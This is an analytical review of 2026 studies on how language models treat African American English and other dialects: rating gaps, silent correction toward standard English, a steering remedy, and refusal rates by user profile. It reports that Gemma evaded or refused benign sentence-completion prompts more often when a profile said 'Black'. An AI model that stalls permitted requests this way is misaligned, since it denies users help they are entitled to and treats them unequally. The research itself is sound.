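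A model's ratings can become more biased when it sees both versions at once. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models score Hofmann and colleagues' pairs on 12 traits, with the two versions scored first separately and then together. They measured each gap as the average difference in scores divided by how much the differences varied. On this scale, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. When scoring the versions separately, all three models rated AAE tweets less articulate, by about 0.6 to 0.7. Most gaps widened when the models saw the versions side by side, and DeepSeek-V3's grew by an average of 52%.

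Employers compare candidates, so the second test is closer to how a company might use a model. But the two versions of a message differ in little except dialect, so the model has little else to base different scores on. Real applicants write different things, which might reduce the effect.

In the side-by-side test, labeling each tweet's dialect for the models often widened the gap further. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding that open mentions of race produce positive stereotypes. The two results are compatible, because a model can describe African Americans favorably and still rate a text lower when a label identifies its dialect.

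They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions the score it had given the standard one. This narrowed the gap for about half of the traits but widened it for others, and the improvements carried over poorly to side-by-side ratings.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten open models 260 messages, each written in AAE, standard American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and asked about the writer as a tenant, neighbor or roommate. Compared with standard American English, negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after AAE, about 13% more likely after Pidgin and about 15% less likely after Nigerian Standard English.

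These effects are small. Abdullah and Orji also compared trivial descriptions, such as a person who likes red and one who likes blue, and the dialects changed the probabilities only modestly more than those descriptions did. Some changes don't form a coherent stereotype, since AAE made both "dirty" and "clean" more likely for a roommate. But all ten models associated AAE more with negative adjectives when judging a roommate.

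The two Nigerian varieties point to the same nationality, so nationality alone cannot explain why models treated them differently. One possible cause is how familiar the models are with each dialect. AAE and Pidgin were the hardest for models to predict, and models also judged them most harshly. The correlation is 0.92, but it comes from only four dialects, and the texts had different sources. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, while the AAE messages were real tweets.

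### Silent correction

A model can treat a dialect unfairly without judging the speaker. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gives the example of a message beginning "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five of six open models preferred to continue it with "I'm going to stay in my room" rather than "Imma stay in my room". A user who wants help finishing a message could get an ending that doesn't sound like them.

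The researchers tested this with 17,479 tweets, using another model to write the standard versions. All six models found the standard ending more probable, even after an AAE beginning. Some of that is expected, because standard English is much more common in their training text. When asked to choose an ending, Phi-4 picked the standard one about 60% of the time. Gemma 3 seemed to be an exception, picking the AAE ending 63% of the time. But it did so only 43% of the time on the 2,000 tweets set aside to test a remedy, so its preference for AAE endings may not be stable.

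In every model, the preference for standard English was strongest in tweets with grammatical constructions such as the double negative in "ain't nobody". The researchers adapted their list of features from Harris and colleagues, whose entries for these constructions contain no slurs. The tweets may contain slurs elsewhere, so this doesn't fully isolate the effect of grammar, but the pattern is hard to explain by loaded words alone.

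The models also classified each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. The answer changed with the dialect for 13% to 48% of tweets, depending on the model. These figures exclude tweets for which the model's answer differed between two AAE versions.

The remedy works like adding a refusal direction, except that this direction runs from standard English to AAE. The researchers added it at four layers. After an AAE beginning, the models then chose an AAE ending 18 to 24 points more often, though they still chose the standard ending between a third and half of the time. Three native speakers also judged the new continuations more natural and less exaggerated.

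### "I'm Black" in a user's profile

Users can also state their race outright, or a product can store it in a profile. Haq and Saldías (2026) compared these explicit signals with dialect in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B for one-sentence responses to about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia, on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a profile, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive; I need help with this." Others had no profile and gave the instruction in AAE, Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore) or standard English.

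Qwen never refused, so the results on refusal come from Gemma alone. Haq and Saldías counted both statements that the model would not or could not answer (hard refusals) and evasions of the task, usually requests for the full prompt (soft refusals).

| Prompt | Soft refusals | Hard refusals | Total as a share of 2,201 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black profile | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| White profile | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
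| Singaporean profile | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| No profile, AAE instruction | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
| No profile, standard instruction | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
| No profile, Singlish instruction | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |

The Black and White profiles differ by only one word. Changing "White" to "Black" raised refusals by 8.2 points in the raw counts, or 7.5 points in a statistical model that allows for differences between prompts. The AAE instruction raised refusals by less than 1 point compared with standard English, a difference that could be due to chance.

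Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak" that lowers refusal to almost nothing. Their own counts do not support this for AAE. Going from the Black profile to the AAE instruction changes several things, and the soft refusals can be followed one change at a time:

replace "Black" with "White": 630 → 440, a drop of 190

remove the profile: 440 → 95, a drop of 345

put the instruction in AAE: 95 → 116, a rise of 21

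Removing the profile accounts for most of the drop, and changing the race accounts for the rest. AAE slightly increased evasions. The paper's headline estimate also mixes the effect of dialect with the effect of removing the profile, because it counts the standard English prompt without a profile as a "dialect" condition. Singlish reduced refusals compared with that prompt. But the paper tested only one wording per dialect, and the Singlish one included a plain request for "one short sentence answer", so the phrasing could have caused the reduction.

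The paper also attributes the refusals to safety filters that react to words such as "Black". This explanation fits the counts poorly, because 1,705 of the 1,743 refusals were soft and the Black profile produced fewer hard refusals than the White one. Many of the prompts were fragments, such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion", and asking for the rest of the sentence is a natural reply to someone who has just asked for help. Gemma still treats users unequally if it makes a Black user explain a request that it would have answered for a white one.

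Identity labels have had mixed effects in other tests. In the persona experiment described earlier, models refused slightly more often when they had to answer as a Black person than as a white one. In POLI-SHIFT, the user's stated race barely changed political answers. Haq and Saldías describe research by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B gave less accurate answers to users whose profiles mentioned poor English or little education.

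### How much comes from words, labels and grammar

These causes affect different outcomes, so no single percentage can divide the unfairness among them. Charged words matter most in moderation, where replacing them removed roughly a third to two-fifths of the flags on AAE tweets that contained such words. They explain much less about how models judge a person's character, where grammar and spelling can produce the stereotypes on their own. Grammar and spelling are probably also the main cause of the gaps in ratings. An identity label changed refusal by about 8 points, but only in one model and almost entirely through evasions.

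The share that slurs contribute to the matched-guise results is still unknown. The cheapest way to estimate it would be to repeat the analysis without the pairs that contain slurs or swear words. A fuller test would write each tweet in both dialects, with and without the loaded word:

effect of grammar and spelling = AAE without the word − standard English without the word

effect of the word = standard English with the word − standard English without it

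The fourth version, AAE with the word, would show whether a model reacts more strongly to the same word when the rest of the tweet is in AAE. When the word is a reclaimed slur, moderation systems should if anything react less strongly, because the dialect makes a friendly use more likely.

The causes also need different remedies. Better examples of harmless swearing and reclaimed slurs could reduce false flags, and a product can leave race out of a user's profile. Neither would change how a model responds to grammar. Haq and Saldías cite an estimate that AAE makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because automatic quality filters remove it, and research in which reward models often scored AAE texts lower. Until developers change this, AAE speakers can protect themselves only by writing in standard English.
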